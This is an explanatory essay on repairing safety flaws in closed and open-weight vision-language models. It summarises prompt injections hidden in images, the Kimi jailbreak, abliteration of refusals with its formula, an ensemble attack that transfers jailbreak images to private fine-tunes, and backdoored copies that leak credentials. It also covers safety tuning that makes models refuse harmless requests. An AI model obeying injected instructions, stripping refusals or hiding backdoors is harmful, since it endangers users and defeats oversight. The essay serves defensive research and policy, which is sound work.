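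In the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) argues that companies have excellent safety teams but can't cover every way people around the world use their systems. The cases from 2025 and 2026 support this. Google has large security teams, yet outsiders found the scaling flaw in several of its products six years after researchers published the basic technique.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals, most visibly bug bounties. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, backed the 2025 paper (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*) and stands to gain business if more AI companies set up bounties. A bounty pays researchers, which a safe harbour doesn't, but the company offering it decides which flaws count and can require silence until it agrees to publication. A safe harbour would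 also protect researchers who test a model uninvited and publish results the company dislikes.

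## Who can fix a flaw once it is found, and whom does the fix reach?

The provider of a closed model can update it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but whoever runs a copy has to install it. This difference matters most when the flaw is in the weights. Many image flaws can be addressed outside the weights, and the company that built the product can make some of those fixes itself, whichever kind of model it uses.

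### Five places to make a repair

Suppose the traveller's assistant has forwarded her email because of the pale lettering in a hotel's picture. Engineers could change how the software prepares pictures, filter the model's inputs or outputs, retrain the model, limit what the assistant may do, or withdraw the model.

| Repair | Who can make it on a closed model | Who can make it on an open-weight model |
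|---|---|---|
| Preparation of pictures | The provider, and any company whose product handles the picture first | Whoever runs the copy, or the maintainers of the software it runs on |
| Filters | The provider, for everyone; customers can add their own | Whoever runs the copy |
| Safety training | The provider | The developer, or anyone with the skill and hardware, but each copy needs the new weights |
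| Limits on an agent's tools | Whoever builds the agent | Whoever builds the agent |
| Withdrawal | The provider | The developer can stop offering downloads; only the people running copies can delete them |

The image-scaling flaw lay in how software prepares pictures, so changing that step is the right repair. Changing it can also disrupt pictures computed to attack a model, for instance by compressing them, until attackers compute pictures that still work after such changes. It wouldn't help the traveller much, because software that blurred the pale lettering would also blur text she wants the assistant to read.

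A filter could extract the words from the hotel's picture and block anything that looks like a command. Engineers can change a filter without retraining the model, so they can respond quickly to a new attack.

Retraining addresses the cause, which is that the model confuses content with instructions, but it takes longer and can alter unrelated behaviour. A bank that runs an open-weight model can retrain its own copy as soon as it discovers a flaw, while a bank that uses a closed model has to wait for the provider.

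If the assistant's tools were limited, such as by the confirmation step that Trail of Bits recommends, the model would still be fooled but the email would stay where it was. *From Models to Services*, a 2026 survey of security for hosted models, assigns this part of the system to the developer who builds on the API, while the provider operates everything up to the interface. This implies that a travel company has to set up the confirmation step itself, even if it builds on a closed model. Such limits do little against image jailbreaks, because the harm is usually in the answer itself.

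### A patch that reaches 40% of copies

A hypothetical example shows how much the reach of a patch can matter. Suppose an image attack succeeds 60% of the time on a model, and a patch cuts that to 5%. If the model is closed and its provider updates every server, the success rate is 5%. If the model is open and a share *c* of the copies receive the patch, the average success rate in percent is

$$5c + 60(1-c)$$

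When 40% of copies are updated, the average is 2 + 36 = 38%. Lowering it to 10% would require patching about 91% of copies.

The share of copies updated can be a poor measure of how many people are protected, because some copies serve millions of people and others sit unused. If the updated 40% of copies handled 90% of all pictures, an attack on a randomly chosen picture would succeed only 10.5% of the time. A few large hosting companies could therefore protect most users by updating promptly.

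The average also means different things for the two kinds of attack. A prompt injector has to attack whichever copy the victim's assistant runs on, so each additional update protects someone. A jailbreaker can choose which copy to attack, so as long as one unpatched copy is within reach, the success rate is still 60%, however many other people have updated.

The 5% for the closed model is the best case. Some providers let business customers stay on a dated version of a model, and a fix released as a new version doesn't protect those customers until they switch. Other customers buy access through a reseller, and according to *From Models to Services*, they normally can't verify which model the reseller is serving.

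A provider's fix can also miss some users of a model that is available both as open weights and through the provider's own service. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with its filter active, and on another company's servers, which ran the official weights with no such filter. If Moonshot improves its filter, only people using Moonshot's service benefit. Agarwal also switched reasoning off in the second setup, so the audit can't isolate the filter's effect.

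### Servers that nobody is responsible for updating

Nobody knows what share of open copies receive updates. The best available evidence about neglected copies comes from a January 2026 survey by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. They scanned the internet for servers running Ollama, a popular program for using open models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

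SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scans found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. About 22% of them, or roughly 38,500, had a model that could read images. Over 48% advertised support for tools, meaning their models could call other software. SentinelOne warns that an attacker could plant instructions in an image and have such a server act on them. It inferred this risk from the servers' capabilities and didn't attack any of them. It also gives no figure for servers that had both image input and tools, which the attack would need.

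Of the servers found, 36% appeared only once in the scans, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of up to 19% of the servers, and many others were on home connections. A cloud company can shut down a customer's dangerous server, but nobody can do the same to a computer in someone's house. SentinelOne concludes that no central action could switch this network off.

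The survey didn't measure patching, but some owners evidently keep old models, at least alongside newer ones. Google's Gemma 2 was the third most common model family in the survey, although Google had replaced it with Gemma 3 in March 2025, early in the scanning period. Exposed servers are probably less well maintained than the average company's servers, so they are a poor guide to how many copies in general go without updates.

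The same few models recur across the servers, and 48% of the servers used the same compression format. SentinelOne notes that one flaw in a popular format could affect a large part of the network at once. This uniformity would also make a repair easier to produce, because one corrected file would suit many owners, but they would still have to download it.

In a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, argued that responsibility after release is shared. In her view, developers can't answer for every misuse, but they should anticipate foreseeable harm and supply tools to reduce it. Meta declined to answer questions about its responsibilities and pointed to the protection tools it publishes for people who build on its Llama models. Microsoft said it assesses the risks of internet-exposed, self-hosted use before releasing a model.

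Companies are more likely to have a managed copy. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), institutions increasingly get open models through catalogues such as Microsoft Foundry, which scan the files, log access and can revoke a model. Repairing a copy that runs on such a platform can work much as it does on a closed service. Tse and colleagues likewise believe that distribution platforms and the organisations that deploy models hold the main controls that remain after release.

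Warning the owners of modified copies requires recognising those copies first. To help with this, Tse and colleagues mention methods that infer which model a variant descends from and watermarks that survive changes to the weights. Developers don't always report using them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of popular open models and found no mention of such methods for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano or Microsoft's Phi-4, though the companies may use them without documenting it.

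### A report that waited for an answer

In July 2026, the security-testing company Mindgard got two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss forbidden subjects such as biological weapons. According to CBS News, Mindgard interfered with the instructions governing the models' behavior and convinced them that they were in a secure testing environment. The jailbreak used only text, so the case shows how a developer handled a report but not how anyone repairs an image flaw.

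Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again about a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email, and CBS News reported that Mindgard had still heard nothing. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC had asked it for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, which draws on BBC reporting. Moonshot said that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in its own tests. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that the company was conducting an internal review.

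Publishing the weights didn't cause the delay, and a closed provider can ignore an email just as easily. But Moonshot could immediately filter requests only on its own service. People running K2.6 elsewhere would have to install new weights or their own filters, and those who wanted the jailbreak wouldn't do either. They also write the model's instructions themselves, so they can repeat this kind of attack without interfering with anyone's service.

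Open weights do let other people act when the developer doesn't. A hosting company that knew about the jailbreak could have written a filter for its copy of Kimi without waiting for Moonshot. But it would have needed the details, and Mindgard withheld the essential ones to avoid helping criminals. Sending them privately to every large host would have required a shared reporting system like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025.

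### Filters for people who run their own models

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper with advice for companies that deploy open-weight models. The paper, which Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, sorts the risks of open models into five categories and 30 narrower types. Its advice is general and doesn't deal specifically with images.

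As Help Net Security reports, the two companies expect retraining and redistribution of weights to lag behind new threats. They therefore recommend keeping protections that can change quickly, including input and output filters, access limits and human oversight. They also advise checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded file is the one its developer published. Otherwise a company may install a patched model that somebody has altered. Acting promptly matters in an open ecosystem because attackers read the same announcements of flaws as defenders do.

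Deployers can build their filters from guard models that developers have published, which are AI models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Meta that looks at the picture and the text together. On Meta's own test, it caught 92% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless ones. It did worse when judging requests before the model answered, catching 62% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 5.2% of harmless ones.

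Even a false-positive rate of 1.6% can be high in practice. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, then among 100,000 answers the guard would catch 92 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,600 of the others. A deployer who blocked every flagged answer would block about 17 harmless answers for each harmful one.

Performance also depends heavily on the test. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, lists a detection rate of 41% for cases with one image and 61% for cases with several, with a false alarm rate of 9% in both. Meta reports that the newer guard did better than the older one on that test, so the lower figures probably reflect harder material. Google's narrower ShieldGemma 2, also from 2025, checks pictures for sexual, violent or dangerous content, so it could pass a drawing that is dangerous only because of what the user asks about it.

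All these guards screen for harmful subject matter, and an instruction to forward someone's email has none, so they are better suited to jailbreaks than to prompt injections. Meta publishes a separate detector for injections, but it accepts only text. A deployer would first have to extract the words from an image, and the distorted lettering in DeepKeep's tests evaded that kind of extraction.

Guards need computing power too. Llama Guard 3 Vision has 11 billion parameters, and the most common model size on the servers SentinelOne surveyed was 8 to 14 billion, so someone running such a model at home might need twice the memory to add the guard. Because the guard's weights are public, an attacker can also compute an image that fools both the guard and the model. Chi and colleagues tried such attacks and found the guard more robust when it checked answers than when it checked requests. A closed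 provider can keep its filters secret, which makes them harder to attack in this way.

### How Google repaired Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows how Google DeepMind, a closed provider, can use its full control of the model to defend it, and how many attacks can still succeed. The researchers worked almost entirely with text and acknowledge that images need further tests, but an instruction in an image creates the same confusion between content and commands.

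In a typical test, a simulated user asked Gemini to summarise the latest email. The email contained an attacker's instructions, and the attack succeeded if Gemini sent the user's passport number to the attacker. An injection also had to work in conversations the attacker hadn't seen. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

To train Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind generated many realistic conversations and used its own attacks to find thousands of injections that worked. It then trained the model on these injections paired with responses that ignored them and did what the user had asked. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar. The table gives attack success rates in percent. TAP and Actor Critic search for effective wording, while Beam Search adds strings of random text.

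| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. (Google calls this a reduction of about 47%, evidently meaning percentage points.) The training also protected the calendar against random text, so some of the protection carried over to a new tool. But an attacker can use whichever method works best, and TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its injection, but it didn't need access to the weights.

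A much simpler measure stopped most of these attacks. After the untrusted content, the researchers added a warning telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning in place, TAP's success rate on the calendar was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. A company that builds on an open model could add the same few sentences today. The warning could block legitimate requests, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private details, for example to book a flight. Shi and colleagues also suspect that it suits their simple one-step attacks and might do worse against multi-step ones.

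These figures are for the model alone. The public version of Gemini has further safeguards that the tests did not include, so attacks on it should succeed less often.

### Patches that stop only the known attack

Google's first test of its repair made the repair look more effective than it was. The researchers tried 1,799 prompts on Gemini 2.5 with injections they had prepared against Gemini 2.0, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When they later prepared injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, the success rate was 94.6%.

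The same thing happened with defences added around the model. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attacks, and in 16 of the 24 pairings the attack did at least as well when it was designed with the defence in mind. A filter that looked for improbable strings of text missed most injections written in ordinary language, and the best attack still succeeded over 90% of the time. Milad Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers who adapt can get past most published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

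Suppose attackers study the hypothetical patch and raise their success rate on patched copies from 5% to 30%. Their success rate would then be 30% on the closed model and average 48% on the open one. Fast distribution would still help, but the gap would shrink from 33 percentage points to 18. A closed provider would then benefit mainly from sending out the next patch quickly and noticing accounts that send thousands of strange requests.

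Outsiders usually can't confirm that the provider of a closed model has fixed a flaw, because they can't tell whether it repaired the model or added a filter that blocks the original attack image. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the old and new weights, compute new attacks on both and compare the results. Attackers can use the same comparison to learn what the patch fixed, then target people who haven't installed the patch.

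A provider may also decide that a reported problem isn't a flaw. In 2025 the security company FireTail found that Gemini obeyed instructions written in characters that users can't see. Google classed this as social engineering, which means tricking people, and declined to fix it. That case involved only text, but Google also treated part of the calendar theft problem as outside its responsibility when it replied to Trail of Bits.

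Such a refusal matters more when the model is closed, because customers can't retrain it. A company that builds on Gemini could still partly protect itself by removing invisible characters before passing text to the model, and by no longer shrinking pictures. Ordinary users of Google's own app can't take either step.

### Repairs that open weights made possible

Researchers have also used CLIP's public weights to make the encoder harder to attack. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, took the original encoder *E* and trained a copy *E′* to give nearly the same output even when an attacker alters the picture. For each training picture *x*, they looked for the small alteration that disturbed the copy most, then adjusted the copy to reduce

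$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert E'(x') - E(x)\rVert^2$$

Here *x′* is the altered picture, and ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. Because the copy's output stays close to the original's, a deployer can replace CLIP with the copy without retraining the connector or the language model. Training the copy requires only pictures, without captions or labels.

The table shows the results of putting a hardened encoder into LLaVA-1.5. The caption score is a standard measure, where higher is better, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers to questions about text in pictures. The attacks changed colour values by at most 4/255 and used the attacked model's weights, including those of the hardened encoder.

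| Test | Original CLIP | Hardened CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, normal pictures | 115.5 | 102.4 |
| Captions, attacked pictures | 3.1 | 40.9 |
| Text questions, normal pictures | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| Text questions, attacked pictures | 0.0 | 10.9 |

With the hardened encoder, a model that attackers could otherwise make useless kept some of its ability under attack. On ordinary pictures, however, its caption score fell by 11% and it gave about a quarter fewer correct answers about text. Someone whose assistant mostly reads receipts might reasonably reject the hardened encoder for that reason. A version hardened against smaller image changes lost less, scoring 109.9 on captions for ordinary pictures, but its score fell to 31.0 under the same attack.

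Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, got better results with encoders trained on adversarial images throughout large-scale training rather than only at the end. They report roughly twice the robustness of earlier methods in captioning. The approach needs a new connector, so a deployer can't simply swap the encoder.

Hardening the encoder doesn't stop typographic attacks, because an encoder that works properly still passes readable words to the language model. It also protects best against changes of the size used in training, and Nie and colleagues' altered pictures used changes up to four times that size. Developers usually train the encoder further, so most current VLMs would each need their own hardened version. An outsider can produce one for an open model, but only the provider, which can use the published method, can produce one for a closed model.

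Some companies are trying to share such scattered repairs. In July 2026 NVIDIA and dozens of other companies founded the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its projects include secure formats for storing weights and digitally signed software patches (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia, tech leaders launch open alliance to strengthen AI security*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on 1 December, a free set of tests and training methods for finding weaknesses in a model, reducing them and measuring the effect. An associated safety index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so that a model can't score well just by refusing everything.

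NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, so it gains from making those models acceptable to cautious companies. The tools could still shorten the time between a report and a repair, but they don't change who has to install the repair. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares release policies, points out that additional users of an open model add protection only if they deploy the defence.

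## What changes when anyone can fine-tune the model?

Someone who draws a burglary plan as a flowchart to get past a model's refusals wouldn't need the drawing with an open-weight model, because he could fine-tune the model to stop refusing. An image jailbreak would still be useful to him only if he wanted a better model than any he could download and run.

Prompt injectors gain much less, since they can't alter the victim's copy. Even removing its refusals wouldn't help them much, because models don't usually learn to refuse a request to forward an email. But they can still look for flaws that a private product inherited from the public model it was fine-tuned from, or publish a tampered copy of a model and hope that the victim installs it.

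### How people remove refusals

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, and with enough examples of compliance, the model stops refusing. Another method, abliteration, takes less computation and removes refusals by editing the weights directly. According to *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), a developer known as FailSpy coined the name in 2024 from "ablation" and "obliteration".

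Abliteration relies on a discovery that Arditi and colleagues made in 2024. As a chat model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers, and the lists for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones in a consistent direction. When the researchers added this average difference to the lists in 13 models, the models refused. When they removed it, the models tended to comply. If *h* is one of the model's lists and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, removal leaves

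$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

Suppose the list is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves (3, 0), so whatever the model stores in the first number is unchanged. This is why an abliterated model can still hold a conversation or describe a photograph. Someone with the weights can make the change permanent, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this takes only a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor.

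VLMs seem to have such a direction too. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in 13 of 15 tests, shifting a VLM's internal numbers along the direction raised refusals more than a random shift of the same size did.

Newer models don't consistently resist abliteration better than older ones. Young compared five pairs of older and newer open models, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, on 972 harmful typed requests. After standard abliteration, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. With a newer editing method that doesn't look for a single direction, the difference ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Young gave each method a limited search budget and ran this second method only once per model, so a patient attacker might do better.

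Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more knowledgeable. In one experiment that Young cites, abliteration raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but raised its score on security tasks only from 46% to 50%. An attacker who wants expert help may therefore still prefer to jailbreak a stronger closed model.

### How common the altered copies are

The AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, by abliteration or other means. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models. In November 2025 a free tool reduced abliteration to a single command. People published about 89 originals a month before that, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

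*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, though one had about 2.6 million. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for some audiences. The two studies counted models differently, so their totals can't be combined to show a trend. Neither reports how many of the models read images, though people often modify model families, such as Gemma, that include VLMs.

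Most of the compressed copies come from people who didn't make the originals. Others repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often for other programs or sites, so deleting the original has little effect. An account responsible for 11% of the compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but any downloaded copies remain.

These models also end up in other software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended them, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, built for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, before the one-command tool appeared, as Ollama made such models easier to install, so easy installation may matter more than the number of altered models.

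### Losing refusals by accident

Developers usually build a VLM by training a language model further on pictures, and this can weaken the refusals it has already learned. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) gave the same text-only questions to two VLMs and to the language models they were built from. After the visual training, the share of unsafe questions that the model didn't refuse rose from 9.5% to 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 3% to 16.5% for MiniGPT-v2.

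Harmful material in the training data partly explains why fine-tuning weakened LLaVA's refusals. Zong and colleagues removed the examples that an automated filter had flagged and retrained LLaVA, but it still failed to refuse 22.5% of the unsafe questions. Although the filter probably missed some harmful examples, the small improvement suggests that harmless training data can weaken refusals too.

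A company that adapts a finished VLM runs the same risk. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, fine-tuned the language part of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL on 205,000 general examples meant to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. The share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter version failed to refuse rose from 0.4% to 45%. The researchers detected refusals by looking for certain phrases, so some of the 45% may have been useless replies, but a company that fine-tuned the model this way to make it more helpful would also have made it much less cautious.

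One possible cause is that a model trained to answer harmless requests it used to refuse may learn to answer harmful ones too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) investigates when this happens in text models.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can make a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures, and another AI model rated the worst of three answers on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score rose from about 1 to 71. When only 10% of the training examples were harmful, it still reached 39.

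The modified model scored 41 on a separate set of questions without pictures, so a company that tested only with text would have underestimated the damage. The two sets contained different questions, which may explain part of the gap. The 10% result also needs checking, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment. Gulati and Raval reduced the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning the model on harmless examples, but did not remove all of it.

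### Restoring refusals with safety data

Developers can restore refusals in much the same way that others remove them. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 pictures with about 3,000 questions and suitable answers. Some of the pictures are harmful in themselves, and each of the harmless ones comes with one acceptable question and one that the model should refuse.

Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on VLGuard took less than an hour on two GPUs and cut the success rate of FigStep, the typographic attack, from 90% to 0%. Fine-tuning on text-only safety examples cut it only to 87%, which supports Gong and colleagues' explanation that training a model to refuse typed requests doesn't cover the same requests in pictures.

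But training on VLGuard alone also made LLaVA-1.5 answer fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The share it answered in a set of these questions fell from 91% to 42%. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 81%.

Later work found that the protection was shallower than the 0% suggests. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned this way learn to refuse based on superficial patterns in the wording, so changing one word could be enough to jailbreak them, and they also refused harmless questions that fit the pattern. The paper proposes removing harmful knowledge from the model instead of training it on examples labelled safe or unsafe. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that VLGuard made another open model, InternVL2-8B, safer but noticeably less helpful.

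Newer safety data can work without causing as many unnecessary refusals. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies requests to locate something in a picture; a harmful one might ask which person looks like a criminal. Fine-tuning on safety examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of such harmful requests from 10% to 97%. Its refusals of harmless requests in a separate test rose from 15% to 25%. The paper cites a 2026 result by Rong and colleagues in which VLGuard made the reasoning version of the same model refuse 95% of harmless requests in that test, up from 21%.

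Safety data has also helped models that control robots. In *HazardArena* (2026), one such model completed unsafe tasks 33% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 4% when the training data included refusals. It completed 36% of the safe tasks in both cases.

Safety data is useful to a company that wants its own copy of the model to behave well, but it doesn't stop someone with the weights from training the refusals away again.

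### Flaws that a private model inherits

When a company fine-tunes an open VLM and keeps the result private, attackers have grey-box access because the base model is public. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters to test whether an attacker could compute a jailbreak image on the public base and use it on the private model. Their simulated attacker didn't know how the company had fine-tuned the model and couldn't query the private model while computing the image.

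An ordinary computed picture often stops working when the target's weights change even slightly, as Lin and colleagues found with LLaVA. Schaeffer and colleagues had got better transfer by computing a picture on several sibling models at once. An attacker who has only the base doesn't have those siblings, so the Simulated Ensemble Attack imitates them. At each step it adds fresh random changes to the weights of the vision encoder, and it looks for a picture that works despite them. If θ stands for the encoder's weights and δ for the random changes, the attack tries to make the average loss small:

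$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[-\log p_{\theta+\delta}(y \mid x, t)\right]$$

The attack also adds a typed instruction on how the model should begin its answer. The table gives success rates in percent over 520 harmful requests for the 7-billion-parameter model. All the fine-tuned versions were trained on a safety dataset designed to improve how VLMs reason about harmful requests.

| Parts that fine-tuning changed | Typed instruction alone | Ordinary computed picture | Simulated Ensemble Attack |
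|---|---|---|---|
| None (the public base) | 15.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 2.3 | 43.1 | 93.1 |
| Language model and connector | 1.5 | 46.3 | 92.6 |
| Language model and encoder | 1.9 | 0.0 | 89.2 |
| All three | 1.9 | 0.0 | 86.5 |

The new attack succeeded 86.5% of the time against the fully fine-tuned model, and at least 96% of the time against the smaller model, however the researchers had fine-tuned it. A company that tested its fully fine-tuned model only with ordinary pictures would have measured a 0% success rate and might have concluded that its changes had removed the flaw.

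Both parts of the attack were necessary. Success on the fully fine-tuned model fell from 86.5% to 1.9% without the random changes to the encoder, and to 17.7% without the typed instruction.

These rates don't show how useful the answers were. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model began its answer as instructed and used none of the listed refusal phrases, so an empty promise to help could count. A separate test is more informative because it used the picture without the typed instruction. The fully fine-tuned model continued provocative pieces of text, and an automated classifier judged 5% of the continuations toxic with no attack and 49% with the picture.

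The picture transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family, so the attack doesn't solve transfer between unrelated models. A company could stop existing pictures from working by moving to a newer base model, but an attacker could download that model and make new ones.

If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the new weights secret, the secrecy may therefore add little protection against jailbreaks computed on the base model. An attacker still has to know or guess which base the company used, but the company may have named it in its marketing. The product's filters and monitoring still work.

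Real products may resist these attacks better than the models in this study. Wang and colleagues started with random noise and set no limit on how much the picture could change, so a filter might flag it as abnormal, though they didn't test filters. Companies may also fine-tune on far more than 205,000 examples. A company can check by trying such pictures on its own product before launch.

Prompt injectors would gain less from this attack, because a victim or a filter might notice a picture of noise on a web page. They would also need the model to issue a particular command, which the study didn't test.

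### Tampered copies

An attacker who can't change the victim's model can build a backdoor into a copy and offer that to the victim instead. The victim downloads the copy, believing it to be the original, and it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

Two 2026 studies show how little it can take to plant a backdoor, though both concern text models. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, the trigger caused it to disclose a project's credentials. In the other study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor called BadEngram in a built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In one experiment, they changed about 0.02%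 of the parameters.

A backdoor's trigger could in principle be a picture, such as a logo on a web page, which would give a prompt injector an unusually reliable attack. Neither study tested this. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss such a backdoor, because testers would have to come across the trigger by chance.

10a Labs found a thousand or more accounts repackaging uncensored models as compressed copies. Many people download models from these accounts, which gives attackers an opportunity because each user has to trust both the stranger who altered the model and the stranger who compressed it.

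### Making open weights harder to misuse

If anyone can train away a refusal, developers might do better to publish models that never learned the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by removing texts about risky biology from the training data. They flagged documents with a word list, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that fewer harmless ones were lost. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

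O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on biology text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example by a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

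Their models read only text. With a VLM, a user could also supply the missing information by photographing a page of a textbook. Developers would also have to filter pictures and diagrams out of the training data, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists how to extend filtering to other kinds of data as an open question. For text, the same survey reports that the effects of filtering out a whole field of science seem to last, while those of filtering out toxic language or examples of compliance with harmful requests don't. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, but according to the survey, a later study found an implementation of filtering ineffective on that model.

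Filtering the training data doesn't prevent a prompt injection in a hotel's picture from telling an assistant to forward an email, because the assistant needs to know how to forward emails to do its job.

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that already has harmful knowledge. During training, developers simulate attempts to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, or scramble how it processes harmful requests, so that later attempts take more work. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful examples or more. When other researchers attack similar models, the best protection lasts only several hundred steps, according to the survey. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The methods that last longest tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

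A defence against one kind of tampering may not stop another. Young cites a test on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, in which abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time despite defences against harmful fine-tuning, compared with 99% without them. Defences aimed at abliteration do better. One cut its success rate from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B by removing the refusal direction during training and teaching the model to refuse without it. Young warns that defences designed around such a direction may lose their value if attackers switch to methods that don't rely on one.

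The newest approach keeps dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the research company AE Studio with collaborators who include staff at Anthropic. They call it GRAM. Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. A text about viruses always trains the virology module but changes the core only some of the time. If *E*₁ is the core and the other *E*ᵢ are the modules, the layer's output for an input *h* is

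$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h)$$

Setting *m*ᵢ to 1 turns a module on, and 0 turns it off. A company could turn the virology module on for an approved laboratory and off for everyone else. It could also delete the module before publishing the weights. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects, which is why Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument.

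GRAM closely matched filtered models in tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers measured what a model still knew about a subject by how much ordinary training would produce the same skill at predicting text on it. In a small experiment with children's stories, turning off the module for one topic left the model with skill equal to 61% of full training on that topic, compared with 65% for a filtered model. Some knowledge remains partly because general language skill helps with every topic. The gap between removed and retained subjects was wider in larger models.

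GRAM did better than filtering when half the training texts had no subject labels, which is likely with real data. With GRAM, the model kept 60% on the removed subjects, against 85% with filtering, because GRAM's modules still absorbed much of the unlabelled material.

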